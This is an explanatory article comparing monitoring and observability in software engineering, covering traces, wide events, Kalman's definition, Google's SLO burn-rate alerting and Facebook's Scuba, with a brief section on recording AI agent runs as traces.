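# Observability and Monitoring in Software Engineering, and What They Show About Work Done by AI

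## Metrics, logs, traces and where the word "observability" came from

Monitoring and observability both concern how software engineers find out what a running program is doing. An online shop may serve thousands of customers at once from hundreds of servers, and nobody can watch it work. Engineers therefore make the program emit data about its own behaviour, called telemetry. Monitoring means collecting measurements chosen in advance, charting them and sending an alert when one crosses a limit. Observability is the degree to which an engineer can work out a system's internal behaviour from its telemetry, including the answers to questions that nobody foresaw. Some engineers think observability is a real change of method, and others think it is a new label for monitoring. The argument now extends to AI systems that work through a task in many steps, because engineers record that work with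 the same kinds of data.

### One request, four records

Grafana, a company that makes charting and tracing tools, explains tracing with a request like the one sent when a customer presses "pay". A web service receives the request and calls a cart service, which calls a payments service, which calls an inventory service. In an example with invented numbers, the request comes from customer 48213, on version 6.2 of the shop's app, and takes 2.3 seconds instead of the usual 0.2. The order goes through. Most of the delay occurs in the inventory service, where the first stock lookup times out and the second works.

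A metric is a number that a system records over time, usually a sum or an average over many requests. If the shop handled 1,200 requests in that minute and the other 1,199 took 0.2 seconds each, the slow request raises the average from 200 milliseconds to just under 202. The 99th percentile, the time that 99% of requests stay within, does not change, because one request in 1,200 falls within the slowest 1%. No later calculation can recover customer 48213's request from the average. Charity Majors, Liz Fong-Jones and George Miranda, in O'Reilly's *What Is Observability?*, a chapter of their 2022 book, grant that metrics are cheap and take up a predictable amount of storage, because a busier day raises the counter but adds no rows.

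A log line is text that the code writes whenever it reaches a point the programmer chose. Here the inventory service might write "stock lookup timed out, retrying", preceded by the time, which is what an engineer would want to know. But the line may well lack the customer's number, the other three services write their logs elsewhere, and lines from other requests in the same second are mixed in. *Observability and the Monitoring of Cloud-Native Applications* (InfoQ, 2017) concludes that logs and metrics together give a good view of individual systems but make it hard to follow a request that has crossed several.

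Traces fill that gap. A trace is the linked record of one request, and a span is one timed step in it. The sample span in OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, a documentation page from an open-source project that publishes common formats for telemetry, has a trace ID, an ID of its own, the ID of its parent, a start time, an end time and a list of attributes. The linking works by passing these IDs along. The web service makes up a trace ID when the request arrives and attaches it, with the ID of its own span, to the call it makes to the cart service. The cart service writes a span with the same trace ID and the web span as parent, then does the same for payments, and so on down. Afterwards a program collects every span with that trace ID and arranges them as a tree. For the slow checkout it would look like this:

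| Span | Parent | Duration | Duration minus the call inside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| web | none | 2.30 s | 0.05 s |
| cart | web | 2.25 s | 0.10 s |
| payments | cart | 2.15 s | 0.25 s |
| inventory | payments | 1.90 s | 1.90 s |

All four services look slow, because each waits for the next. Only the last column picks out inventory, and computing it requires knowing which call happened inside which. Tracing is hard to add to an old system because every service on the path has to pass the IDs on, including code that other people wrote. Teams also tend to sample, as InfoQ noted, to limit overhead and storage. They keep only some of the events and weight those so that totals can still be estimated.

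A wide event is a structured record of one unit of work, with many fields. In *Using Canonical Log Lines for Online Visibility*, Brandur Leach described a version called the "canonical log line", which a service writes at the end of each request to record everything important about it. Leach placed it between metrics and ordinary logs. An engineer can use ordinary logs to answer an unplanned question, such as how often a particular user connects over an outdated encryption protocol, but has to search through a lot of unrelated information. Vector's *New Reduce transform* (2020), an announcement from the makers of a log-processing tool, reproduces a sample line from the payments company Stripe. It includes the request's path, its status, its duration of 0.009 seconds, the 34 database queries it made, the key the caller used and how much of the caller's quota was left. For the slow checkout,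 the line would include the customer number, app version, country, number of items in the cart, total duration, number of stock lookups and the result. A wide event with a trace ID and a parent is a span with many attributes, so the two are similar despite their different names.

### Cardinality and dimensionality

Cardinality is the number of distinct values a field can take. The HTTP status code, the three-digit number a web server uses to report the outcome of a request, has low cardinality because there are only a few dozen codes, such as 200 for success and 404 for a missing page. A customer number has high cardinality because every customer has a different one. Dimensionality is the number of fields on each record. A record with only a country and a status code has two dimensions. Majors, Fong-Jones and Miranda want records with hundreds or even thousands.

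Cardinality matters because metric systems keep a separate series of numbers for each combination of labels that occurs. Four services, ten countries and five classes of outcome make at most 200 series, which is a small number. Adding the customer number, for a shop with a million customers, raises the maximum to 200 million. In a store of wide events, the customer number is one more field on a row that the system would write anyway, so storage grows with the number of requests.

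It is less clear how soon metric systems reach this limit. Majors, Fong-Jones and Miranda write that even a few hundred hosts are too many to use the hostname as a label. But Yuri Shkuro, who created the tracing system Jaeger, points out in *Mastering Distributed Tracing* that modern metric stores such as Prometheus can record which host a value came from, and that this label helps during an investigation even if it is useless for alerts. The claim about hostnames therefore looks too strong, but the claim about customer numbers still holds, and that is the one that matters for finding customer 48213.

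Reducing data to a coarser form also loses detail that no storage engine can recover. For example, anyone can work out the decade from a date of birth, but not the date from the decade.

### Kalman's definition

Kalman introduced the word "observability" in *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960) for physical systems that engineers want to steer, such as aircraft and chemical reactors. The state of such a system is the smallest set of numbers engineers need now to predict what it will do next. Its outputs are the quantities they can measure directly. The system is completely observable if measuring its outputs over some finite period is enough to determine its exact state.

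The state of a car moving along a straight road at constant speed consists of two numbers, its position and its speed. Someone who can measure only the position can still calculate the speed by measuring twice and dividing the distance travelled by the time between measurements. But someone who can read only the speedometer can't work out the car's position, however long they watch. The car's state is therefore observable from position measurements but not from speedometer readings.

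For linear systems there is an exact test, which Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, gives as a lemma. Write the system as $\dot{x} = Fx$ and $y = Hx$, where $x$ is the state, made up of $n$ numbers, $F$ describes how the state changes, $y$ is the output and $H$ describes how the output depends on the state. The system is completely observable when

$$\operatorname{rank}\,\big[\,H',\; F'H',\; \dots,\; (F')^{\,n-1}H'\,\big] = n$$

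The prime swaps rows and columns, and the rank is the number of linearly independent columns, meaning columns that can't be made by scaling and adding the others. With the position sensor, the car's two columns are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the rank is 2, which equals the number of state variables. With the speedometer, the columns are (0, 1) and (0, 0), so the rank is 1. Gilbert (1963) made the general point that an unobservable system has modes of behaviour that nobody can determine by measuring its outputs.

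Software engineers borrow the idea but not the test, because the test needs $F$ and $H$ written out. Nobody has those for an online shop, whose state includes the memory of every server and whose behaviour is far from linear. Shkuro reports that Bryan Cantrill, one of the creators of the debugging tool DTrace, argued at a conference in 2018 that engineers can never know the complete internal state of a software system, so Kalman's yes-or-no measure would always come out as zero. Cantrill preferred to ask how far a system allows a human to ask and answer questions about it. His argument is a little unfair to Kalman, whose rank is a count (the car with the speedometer scores one out of two), but an online shop has no agreed list of state variables to count against. Practitioners still ended up with a graded notion, and a speaker on a podcast by Google's reliability engineers called observability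 a spectrum.

A second difference is that Kalman took the instruments as given, whereas software engineers write their own and can add a field and release a new version if the outputs do not suffice. Majors, Fong-Jones and Miranda do not allow this in their definition. They say a system has observability if engineers can understand any state it gets into, "no matter how novel or bizarre", without shipping new code to do so.

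### From Twitter's charts to "unknown unknowns"

Twitter's engineers used the word in public before any of this was being discussed. In a post of 9 September, Twitter (2013) described the work of its Observability team, which ran a platform for collecting, storing and presenting metrics. Twitter had broken one large program into hundreds of services, and the platform gathered about 170 million metrics every minute from tens of thousands of endpoints. The average dashboard had 47 charts. An engineer who wanted an alert wrote a query with a threshold and a time window, for example to detect a value that had been too high in seven of the last ten minutes, and the system evaluated over 10,000 such queries a minute. The platform used about 1.5% of the machines in a data centre. Each metric carried a label for its origin, such as the host, which is further evidence against the claim about hostnames.

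By the definitions at the start of this section, that platform is a large monitoring system. Twitter also had a tracing system, Zipkin, but listed it under "related systems" and said that it did not contribute to monitoring, though engineers relied on it for debugging. Three years later, Twitter (2016) used "observability" for all of the same team's work, which had four pillars: monitoring, alerting, tracing and log analysis.

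Some engineers then began to contrast observability with monitoring. Cindy Sridharan's *Monitoring in the time of Cloud Native*, based on a 2017 Velocity conference talk, was one starting point. InfoQ's report on it that November noted that people already disagreed about what "observability" meant. Sridharan took a moderate position. *Monitoring and Observability*, a chapter of a short book O'Reilly published in 2018, describes observability as a superset of monitoring that complements it but does not replace it.

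Majors co-founded Honeycomb, which sells a tool for exploring detailed events. In *Observability*, a post for the company, she wrote that "monitoring" suggests building a system first and then checking it for known problems. The slogan about known unknowns and unknown unknowns came from that post. A known unknown is a question engineers knew to ask but couldn't yet answer, such as how full the disk is. An unknown unknown is a question nobody had thought to ask, such as why checkout is slow only for customers on version 6.2 with more than forty items in the cart. A slide shown at QCon London (2018) summarized the argument in two lines, "monitoring => observability" and "known unknowns => unknown unknowns".

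The timing was due to a change in software architecture. Once companies had split their programs into many services, a request could make 20 or 30 hops between machines, by Majors, Fong-Jones and Miranda's estimate, and failures came less and less often from a single part that someone could have thought to watch. But in the InfoQ interview *Charity Majors on Observability and Understanding the Operational Ramifications of a System*, Majors advised anyone who could get by with one simple program and a handful of checks to do so.

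Honeycomb has said that it borrowed the term "observability" in 2016 from Wikipedia's entry on control systems. But a side note at the end of Majors's post says the company adopted it because Netflix, Twitter and others used it internally, and because many customers missed the tools they had used at large companies. Both accounts can be true. If they are, the word that Honeycomb set against dashboards and thresholds came partly from a company whose Observability team had built a great many of them. In a footnote to the same post, Majors allows that observability could be called a subset of monitoring, the reverse of Sridharan's arrangement, and asks only what else to call the older practice.

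### The record an AI agent leaves

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps by calling tools. The model only produces text. An ordinary program around it reads that text, carries out any tool call the model has requested, such as running a search or editing a file, adds the result to the text so far and calls the model again. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. The whole attempt, from instruction to final output, is one agent run. Every step passes through the surrounding program, which can record it with a start and an end time. The program has to keep most of the steps anyway, because they become part of the model's input for the next step. A run can therefore be recorded as a trace, with the run as the tree and each model call or tool call as a span. The documentation for Arize AI's OpenInference project gives a sample span with the same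 kinds of IDs and times as a web request's, plus the input text, which a span from a shop's checkout would not have.

### The question underneath

In the example of customer 48213, an engineer might suspect a week later that checkout is slow for everyone on version 6.2. If the shop kept only metrics and nobody had labelled them by version, the engineer cannot break down last week's data by version, and has to add the label, release the change and wait for the problem to recur. If the shop kept a wide event for every request and included the version, the engineer can check with a query in seconds. Even with wide events, someone has to choose the fields in advance, and the shop pays for every field and row whether or not anyone looks at them. Engineers disagree about how far they must choose their questions before they collect the data.

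## The case for monitoring a few signals chosen in advance

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, decide most of what to monitor before anything breaks, mainly to limit interruptions to whoever is on call rather than to save on storage. Someone is on call at every hour, and an alert to that person's phone, called a page, interrupts work during the day and sleep at night. *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of Google's 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering*, explains that when pages come too often, people second-guess them, then skim them, and eventually ignore even the one that matters.

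Most of this advice rests on the view that human attention is scarce, since an engineer can react with urgency only a few times a day. A page should therefore concern something urgent that users notice or soon will, and require an action that takes thought. If the response is always the same, a script should carry it out. Google also tells engineers never to page anyone just because "something seems a bit weird", except in narrow security audits. In *My Philosophy on Alerting*, the essay behind the chapter, Ewaschuk calls an alert broken if it is right less than half the time, and considers too much monitoring harder to fix than too little.

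### Symptoms, causes and the four golden signals

A symptom is what users experience, and a cause is the reason for it. In the online shop, "customers get an error when they press pay" is a symptom and "the database refuses connections" is a cause. Google's engineers page mainly on symptoms and use causes to help with debugging.

Ewaschuk argues that a team has to catch the symptom anyway, because it can have causes nobody has thought of. An alert on the cause then duplicates the alert on the symptom, and both need tuning. Often the cause is also harmless. For example, a database server may be unreachable because an engineer is retiring it and another server has taken over. For customer 48213, an alert on every timeout would have paged someone about an order that succeeded.

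Whether a problem is a symptom or a cause depends on the team. Slow reads are a symptom for the team that runs the database and a cause for the team that runs the website.

White-box monitoring uses numbers from inside the system, such as a server's count of errors. Black-box monitoring tests the system from outside, as a user would, for example with a program that places a test order every minute. If the test order fails, something is wrong right now, so black-box tests suit paging, but they are almost useless for problems that have not started yet. White-box data can reveal a disk that is about to fill, or failures that retries hide from users. Engineers also need it for debugging. If the web server measures slow replies from the database while the database's own figures show fast ones, the network between them is a likely cause.

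Google uses a lot of white-box monitoring and a modest amount of black-box monitoring. Rabenstein (2016), in *Alerting for Distributed Systems*, a talk about the music service SoundCloud, argues against relying on test requests alone, because they may differ from what real users send and can take a long time to reveal rare failures.

If a team can measure only four things about a service that people use, Google recommends these "golden signals":

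- Latency is the time a request takes. Failed requests need a separate figure, because a quick error makes the average look better.
- Traffic is the demand on the system, such as requests per second.
- Errors are requests that fail, including replies slower than the team has promised.
- Saturation is how full the most limited resource is, including forecasts such as "the disk will fill in four hours".

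Google judges that a team will have at least decent coverage if it pages someone when any of the four signals shows a problem. Google counts the requests in each range of durations, because an average hides slow requests.

Saturation is an exception to the rule about alerting on symptoms, because users notice nothing until the disk is full. Rabenstein compares a fixed limit of 85% with a rule that uses the trend. The fixed limit triggers an alert for a disk that levels off safely above 85% but not for one that is well below it and filling fast, while the trend rule handles both cases correctly.

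The chapter also advises engineers to keep the monitoring system small, because a complicated one becomes fragile and hard to change. It calls signals that aren't shown on any ready-made dashboard or used by any alert "candidates for removal". This advice contrasts most sharply with observability as Majors and others define it, because the fields that might answer an unforeseen question are often ones nobody uses today.

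The contrast is less sharp in Google's practice than in that sentence. Google's *Monitoring*, a chapter of a 2018 companion workbook, tells engineers not to export metrics just because they are easy to produce. But the company also keeps large volumes of detailed logs and tends to find root causes in them, because the information is often missing from the metrics. One team needed to use an ID with millions of possible values to look up the items an incident had affected. The ID was impractical as a metric label, so the team left the IDs in the logs and wrote a script to search them. The advice on removal therefore applies best to the part of the system that raises alerts and draws charts, and would be a poor rule for everything a company records.

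### Too many alerts at Bigtable and Gmail

Google sets service level objectives (SLOs) for its internal services. An SLO is now usually the share of requests that must be good over a period, such as 99.9% in 30 days. Bigtable, a large database that other Google services use, once had a cruder SLO: a target for the average performance that a well-behaved test client experienced. The slowest 5% of requests were often much slower than the rest, which made the average worse.

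The engineers received emails as the average approached the limit and pages when it exceeded the limit. There were so many alerts that the engineers spent much of their time looking for the few they could act on, and they often missed the problems that affected users. While the team worked on Bigtable's performance, it relaxed the target to the 75th percentile of latency and switched off the email alerts. With fewer interruptions, the engineers had time to fix the underlying faults.

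This is Google's account of its own work, and it doesn't give the number of pages before and after the change. It supports the claim that surplus alerts can hide real trouble. It gives weaker support for alerting on symptoms rather than causes, because Bigtable's alerts already measured something a client would feel, but the team had picked a bad number. The new target also ignored the slowest quarter of requests, where the trouble was. Google defends this as a temporary sacrifice for a better service later.

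Early Gmail is a better example of the argument about causes. An alert fired whenever the scheduling software dropped one of many thousands of tasks, each of which served a fraction of a percent of users. The engineers built a tool to get the scheduler working properly again, then argued over whether to automate the whole response. Some feared that a convenient workaround would delay a proper fix.

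### Spending an error budget

Suppose the shop promises that 99.9% of requests will be good over 30 days. The remaining 0.1% is its error budget. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so the budget allows 43.2 minutes of total failure. At a steady 1,200 requests a minute, the shop handles 51.84 million requests over the 30 days, and 51,840 of them may fail.

Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, also from the workbook, explains why it works badly to page someone whenever more than 0.1% of requests failed in the last ten minutes. Ten minutes at that rate uses only 0.02% of the month's error budget, so a team could receive 144 alerts a day, ignore them all and still meet its target. Waiting until errors have lasted an hour is worse, because a total outage would use about 140% of the budget before anyone was paged.

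Google's solution is to measure how fast the budget is going. The burn rate is the actual error rate divided by the permitted one:

$$\text{burn rate} = \frac{\text{share of requests that fail}}{1 - \text{SLO}}$$

At a burn rate of 1, the budget runs out exactly at the end of the 30 days. Since 30 days are 720 hours, the share of the budget that a problem uses is

$$\text{budget used} = \text{burn rate} \times \frac{\text{hours}}{720}$$

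At a burn rate of 14.4, 1.44% of requests fail, and one hour uses 14.4/720, or 2%, of the budget. For the shop, that is about 1,037 failures among the hour's 72,000 requests, and the budget would last 50 hours at that pace. Google suggests paging someone at this point. The alert fires sooner when the problem is worse. If every request fails, the average failure rate over the past hour passes 1.44% after about 52 seconds, when the outage has also used 2% of the budget.

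An alert based on the past hour alone would keep firing for most of an hour after a repair. Google therefore adds a shorter window, and the alert fires only while both windows exceed the limit. Its recommended settings for a 99.9% target are these:

| Burn rate | Long window | Short window | Budget used over the long window | Time until the budget runs out | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4 | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 2% | 50 hours | page |
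| 6 | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 5% | 5 days | page |
| 3 | 24 hours | 2 hours | 10% | 10 days | ticket |
| 1 | 3 days | 6 hours | 10% | 30 days | ticket |

A ticket goes into a queue for working hours, so a slow leak gets attention without waking anyone.

The calculation uses only the number of bad requests, the total number of requests and the target, so it does not depend on what caused the failures. A damaged cable, a faulty release and an expired certificate all raise the fraction of bad requests, and so would a fault that nobody at the company has imagined, provided it makes requests fail. The engineers therefore do not have to list every way the shop can break, which would be impossible.

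The method does need plenty of requests. In a service that receives ten an hour, one failure makes an hourly error rate of 10% and uses 13.9% of the monthly budget. (Google's text calls this a burn rate of 1,000, but 10% is only 100 times the allowed 0.1%.) The alert then pages someone about a single failure, which may mean nothing. Google suggests adding artificial requests, combining related services or lowering the target. However, artificial requests can hide a problem by succeeding while real ones fail. The settings are also unsuitable for lenient targets such as a 90% SLO, where even a total outage has a burn rate of only 10 and an alert set at 14.4 could never fire.

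### Where success comes in

Google's *Implementing SLOs* recommends measuring success as the number of good events divided by the total number of events. Someone has to decide what "good" means before counting starts. It could mean a reply within 100 milliseconds, or a stock figure based on data less than ten minutes old.

In the workbook's main example, a mobile game, every reply counts as successful unless its status code starts with a 5, which signals a server error. Over four weeks, 3,557,865 of 3,663,253 requests succeeded, or 97.123%. "Not found" replies and pages that show a player someone else's score therefore count as successes.

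Google's 2016 chapter counts a reply with the success code 200 but the wrong content as an error. Counting codes at the load balancer, which distributes incoming requests, catches complete failures reasonably well. Only end-to-end tests, which run the whole system and check its output, can detect wrong content.

The game has such a test for the program that compiles its league tables. The engineers keep some hand-picked data for which they know the right result, and each time the program runs they measure what share of those entries comes out correct. They use that share to infer how accurate the results are for real users, so, as Google notes, the hand-picked data must resemble the real data. The approach also works only if someone can write down the right answer beforehand, which is easy for a league table.

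Even counting errors takes work. One advertising team at Google ran about 50 services, and each had a script with its own special cases for identifying errors. The workbook's sample script counts responses with a status code between 500 and 599, except for debugging requests, report pages and one kind of password exception. The team replaced the scripts with a shared library that determined, at the time of the request, whether an error affected a user, and recorded the result in both the logs and the metrics. Google reports that false alarms fell significantly.

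However carefully a team defines "good", the count records only the number of good requests. If the shop counts any completed order as good, customer 48213's checkout, which included a timeout and a retry, counts the same as one that ran smoothly in 0.2 seconds. The ratio is a fair measure of how often the shop succeeds, but it doesn't show what happened during each successful request.

### Failures nobody predicted

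One objection is that people choose signals based on failures they already know about, so nobody will have written an alert for a new kind of outage.

Ewaschuk's argument for alerting on symptoms also answers this objection. Users care about only a few things, such as whether the service works, how fast it is and whether their data is safe. A team that watches those will notice a new fault whatever its cause, including problems "you haven't thought of yet". As a defence of alerting, this seems right for most large outages. The team has to predict what users want, which changes more slowly than the ways a service can fail them, since those change with every release.

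Monitoring a few chosen signals reveals a new fault only if the fault changes one of them. Wrong content returned with a code 200 can leave them all unchanged, and so can a fault that affects few people. Suppose checkout always fails for customers on version 6.2 of the app with more than forty items in the cart, and these failures make up 0.05% of requests. The burn rate is 0.5, so no alert in the table fires. Over 30 days 25,920 requests fail, and the shop still meets its target even though those customers can never check out. Ewaschuk concedes a similar exception for a known fault too small to stand out from the ordinary error rate. He recommends alerting on its cause, which is possible only if someone knows the cause.

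Measuring in the wrong place has the same effect. Lerner and Abrams of Google told the SREcon conference in 2024 that their server data did not show many of the outages that concerned them. A bug in a new version of a phone app could break an important feature while the servers kept responding normally.

Noticing a fault is also only the first step in repairing it. Google's workbook acknowledges that SLO dashboards show that a service is missing its target but not necessarily why. *Observability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Majors, Fong-Jones and Miranda, 2026) goes further, calling metric-based SLO alerts "not actionable" because they give no guidance on the fix. That is too harsh if acting includes undoing the latest release, which an engineer can do without understanding the bug. Google recommends showing software versions on the dashboard so that engineers can see whether a recent change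 might be the cause.

### What Google has changed since 2016

Much of the advice still stands. On the website for *Site Reliability Engineering*, Google refers readers of the original alerting chapter to the workbook's guidance on burn rates and to a 2019 article by two Google engineers. *Alerting*, the guidance for the widely used open-source monitoring system Prometheus, still recommends reading Ewaschuk's essay and having as few alerts as possible.

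Davidovič and Beyer (2019) softened the rule about causes in *Reduce toil through better alerting*. They complained that engineers worried about whether an alert was for a symptom or a cause when they should have been asking whether it was useful. They proposed building SLO alerts first, then warnings of trouble ahead, and finally alerts on unusual states that may need investigation. If more than one or two of the last ten incident reports described a problem that the SLO alerts missed, they advised the team to correct its indicators, or ask whether it was right to call the event an outage, instead of adding more alerts of the other kinds. They also admitted that engineers had built their alerting mostly on "opinion and conjecture" and had seldom analysed which arrangements work best. The same criticism applies to the 2016 chapter, whose evidence is experience and a few stories.

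Google has also moved its measurements closer to the user. *Product-Focused Reliability for SRE* starts from what people are trying to do with a product and works back to what engineers should protect. Engineers following this approach still watch symptoms, but the aim is to choose better ones.

The bigger change is that Google is adding alerts from models that learn a service's normal behaviour and flag departures from it. In 2016 it avoided "magic" systems that try to learn thresholds, apart from simple rules for sudden changes in traffic. Malesevic and Heiser explain the change in *AI in SRE*, a Google Cloud post from May 2026. Fixed objectives work tolerably when customers use a service in much the same way, but many cloud products have customers with very different workloads, and no single threshold suits them all.

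A longer Google paper, which both of them helped write, is less confident about this. In *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues report that detecting anomalies in telemetry has proved difficult because a new feature or an ordinary shift in traffic can look like a fault. They also concede much of the objection about new failures, writing that metrics, logs and traces are "inherently limited to detecting known failure modes", partly because teams tend to add alerts after something has gone wrong.

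As a backstop, they describe Detectr, a system that uses a language model to sort through support tickets, forum posts and social media, group related complaints and report likely outages. They say it has cut the impact of outages on customers by hundreds of hours in total, but do not explain how they calculated this. The concession covers logs and traces as well as metrics, so it is not an argument for collecting more telemetry. Detectr relies on customers who noticed a problem and complained.

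## The case for keeping detailed events and asking questions later

An alert on a few chosen signals misses a fault that barely changes them, such as a checkout that always fails on version 6.2 of the app when the cart holds more than forty items. To prepare for such faults, Majors, Fong-Jones and Miranda want engineers to keep a wide event for every unit of work, with as many fields as they can think of, and decide later what to ask. After a single complaint, an engineer can then count failures by app version and cart size within seconds, even though nobody planned that count.

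Majors and Fong-Jones have a commercial interest in this argument. Both work for Honeycomb, which sells this kind of tool and sponsored the second edition of their book, according to Honeycomb's *The Second Edition of Observability Engineering Is Here* (2026). In a June 2026 press release, Honeycomb called the book's thesis and the direction of its product "the same argument". Many accounts of the method come from people who benefit if readers adopt it, but readers can check the arithmetic themselves.

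### Observability 2.0

By 2024 many companies sold metrics, logs and traces together under the name "observability", and Majors had stopped trying to correct them. Instead, Majors (2024) gave observability version numbers in *Is It Time To Version Observability?*, following the software convention that a new first digit marks a release as incompatible with the last one. "Observability 1.0" means storing metrics, logs and traces separately, and "Observability 2.0" means storing wide events once and deriving everything else from them.

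Metrics and traces are simple to derive from detailed events. Counting the events in each minute gives the traffic, and dividing the number of failed events by the total gives the error rate. Sorting the events by duration gives the 99th percentile, and grouping them by trace ID gives the traces. The original events cannot be reconstructed from any of these results.

The main difference is therefore whether engineers choose how to group the data before the code writes it or when they run a query. In the second edition, Majors and colleagues argue that engineers who fix the shape of their data in advance also limit what they can investigate later. In a November post, Majors (2024) suggested that buyers ask how many times a tool will store their data. A tool that displays several separate stores on one screen would fail that test. In an interview with GOTOpia, Majors complained that only the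 engineer connects such stores, by comparing the shapes of graphs by eye and copying text from one tool to another.

The first chapter of the 2022 edition, on O'Reilly's website, lists questions that an engineer should be able to answer without preparation. One is why the 142nd slowest user's requests are slow. Another is where to find the timeouts that users complain about when even the 99.99th percentile looks fast. If a shop receives 51.84 million requests a month, 5,184 of them are slower than that percentile, and they could all time out without changing it on the graph.

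Majors has since defended "2.0" as more than a brand, saying in *On Versioning Observabilities (1.0, 2.0, 3.0…10.0?!?)* that new start-ups had also begun to build on wide events, usually with a database called ClickHouse. If so, the design is no longer unique to Honeycomb.

In 2026, the argument also covers code that AI tools write. Fong-Jones says in the press release that when AI agents write most of the changes, people can't check them by reading every line, so the proof has to come from telemetry. Majors, in *Your data is made powerful by context*, adds that engineers have so far used intuition to fill the gaps between their tools, which agents can't do.

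The same post cites Kyle Forster, who founded a company that makes AI tools for reliability engineers. He found that traditional metrics, logs and traces made up less than 30% of what the company's tools consulted, and concluded that good AI reasoning needs much less observability data than most people thought. The figure is also consistent with Majors's view that the agents were looking for richer data than those three sources contain.

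### What a million user IDs do to a metric

To find the 142nd slowest user from a metric, the shop would have to label it by user, which multiplies the number of series just as a customer number does. With 20 endpoints (the addresses for each kind of request, such as "pay"), 50 hosts and 5 status codes, the metric has at most 20 × 50 × 5 = 5,000 series. A million user IDs raise the maximum to 5 billion.

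The shop gets 51.84 million requests a month, too few to fill that many series, and most of the series it did fill would contain only a few requests each. So it would be storing something close to individual requests, in a format that suits long runs of numbers.

### How Facebook's Scuba answered unplanned questions

Facebook had a store of this kind by 2013. Majors used it while working there, and it inspired Honeycomb. Abraham, Allen and colleagues, in *Scuba*, explain that Facebook's engineers had relied on graphs computed in advance and hand-written scripts, which had become too rigid and slow by 2011. Other systems at the company could answer new questions, but they typically received data a day late and took minutes to run a query. Scuba worked like this:

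1. An engineer adds a logging call to the program. Each time the program reaches it, the call writes a row with the time, the field names, their types and their values. Since every row describes its own layout, nobody has to declare a table first, and an engineer adds a field simply by writing it.
2. Scuba receives the rows in batches. For each batch it picks two storage nodes at random and uses the one with more free memory, so a large table ends up spread across the whole cluster. Users can usually query a row within a minute of the event.
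3. A user sends a query, which must include a time range. Scuba has no index on any field, meaning no sorted list that would let it jump to the rows with a given value. It skips blocks of data from outside the time range and scans every row in the rest.
4. The machine that receives the query shares it with four others. Each of these five machines does the same, and so on until the query reaches every machine. Four rounds are enough for 625 machines.
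5. Each machine computes a partial answer from its own rows, and the machines above it combine these answers on the way back. For an average, each machine returns a sum and a count, because a plain average of averages would be wrong when some machines hold more matching rows than others.
6. Scuba leaves out machines that do not reply in time and warns the user if 99.5% or less of the expected data is present. The answer usually takes a few hundred milliseconds.
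7. Every 15 minutes, a clean-up program deletes rows that are too old. Most tables have limits of 30 days and 100 gigabytes, and the oldest rows go first when a table is too big. Facebook could also keep a fixed fraction of the older rows.

An index speeds up searches on fields that someone expected to matter. Scuba scans everything, so an engineer can search an obscure field without having indexed it first. This takes a lot of computing: Scuba needed hundreds of servers with 144 gigabytes of memory each, and in a test on 160 machines, throughput stopped rising once eight clients were sending queries at the same time.

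Later stores reduce the work by keeping each field in its own column, so a query reads only the fields it needs. Majors, Fong-Jones and Miranda (2022), in *Observability Engineering*, report that Honeycomb's store took in over 1.5 million spans a second in late 2021. It answered half of its queries within 50 milliseconds and 99% within five seconds.

Much of Scuba's use was ordinary monitoring. Abraham and colleagues describe an engineer, "Julie", who starts from a dashboard with tens of graphs and looks into the data when one of them changes. They also describe "Bob", a product specialist who studies how people respond to changes in the website or app. Even when nothing has failed, Bob looks for patterns by location, age, device, app version and the words in bug reports, without knowing which of these might matter or even which columns a table has. The paper gives no example of something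 he found, so it is hard to judge how well this worked.

### A search through a million requests

Suppose 1,000 of the shop's next million requests fail. The failure rate is 0.1%, which is exactly what a 99.9% target allows, so nobody gets a page. But all 1,000 failures come from customers who use version 6.2 of the app, live in Portugal and pay through provider P, and every request of that kind fails. If each of the three values occurs in a tenth of all requests, independently of the others, the numbers look like this:

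| Requests included | Total | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Version 6.2 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Version 6.2, Portugal | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Version 6.2, Portugal, provider P | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |

A metric with labels for version, country and provider would also reveal this, and with ten values for each label it would need only 1,000 series. But someone would have had to choose that combination in advance, and a record with 50 fields has 19,600 possible combinations of three.

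Three separate metrics, one for each field, would avoid the multiplication. They would show that all the failures came from version 6.2, from Portugal and from provider P, but not how many requests with all three values succeeded. The engineer therefore could not tell a total outage for a small group from an occasional fault in a larger one.

Majors and colleagues call their search procedure the core analysis loop. The engineer starts from the alert or complaint and checks on a graph that something changed. The engineer then looks for fields that correlate with the change, either by reading some of the affected rows or by grouping requests by one field after another. If the cause is still unclear, the engineer keeps only the suspicious group and searches again. Each new row of the table in the example is one more round of this loop.

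Majors and colleagues hope this method will let people who barely know a system find faults that used to require its longest-serving engineers. A newcomer can group events by fifty fields in turn, but still has to know what the fields mean. Doing this by hand is also slow, and in the second edition Majors and colleagues say the loop works best when a program runs it. That edition includes advice on using AI assistants for this.

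### Comparing one group with the rest

The engineer selects the 1,000 failures, and the program works out how often each value of each field occurs among them and among the other 999,000 requests. It then sorts the values by the difference between the two rates. Version 6.2 occurs in 100% of the failures and 9.9% of the rest, and the figures for Portugal and provider P are the same. All three appear at the top of the list after one pass, so the program does not have to try all 19,600 sets of three. The engineer can then filter by all three and see that every matching request failed.

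Honeycomb's version is called BubbleUp. The engineer draws a box around the odd part of a graph, and BubbleUp compares the events inside the box with those outside it. Majors and colleagues describe a real incident in which some requests had become slow. BubbleUp ranked 63 fields, and the top result was that 98% of the slow events came from one zone (a separate group of the cloud provider's data centres), compared with 17% of the other events. Another result pointed to one type of virtual machine. The cause was a network problem across the whole zone, which the provider had not yet reported.

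Comparing one field at a time can miss some patterns. Suppose requests fail only when either the app or the server is old and the other is new. Half of the requests come from old apps and half go to old servers, independently. Old apps then account for half of the failures and half of the successes, and so do old servers. Neither field stands out, so the engineer has to group by both to see the fault.

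The opposite problem is that the program can report differences that are due to chance. If it compares 1,000 fields unrelated to the fault, about ten will show a difference that would arise by chance only 1% of the time. Majors likes how fast the number of combinations grows, since eight fields allow 255 and fifty allow more than a quadrillion. But extra combinations can turn up coincidences as well as real patterns, so an engineer should check a surprising result against fresh data. Even a real difference may not be the cause of the fault, because the selected requests may differ from the rest in other ways too.

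### The selected group can consist of successes

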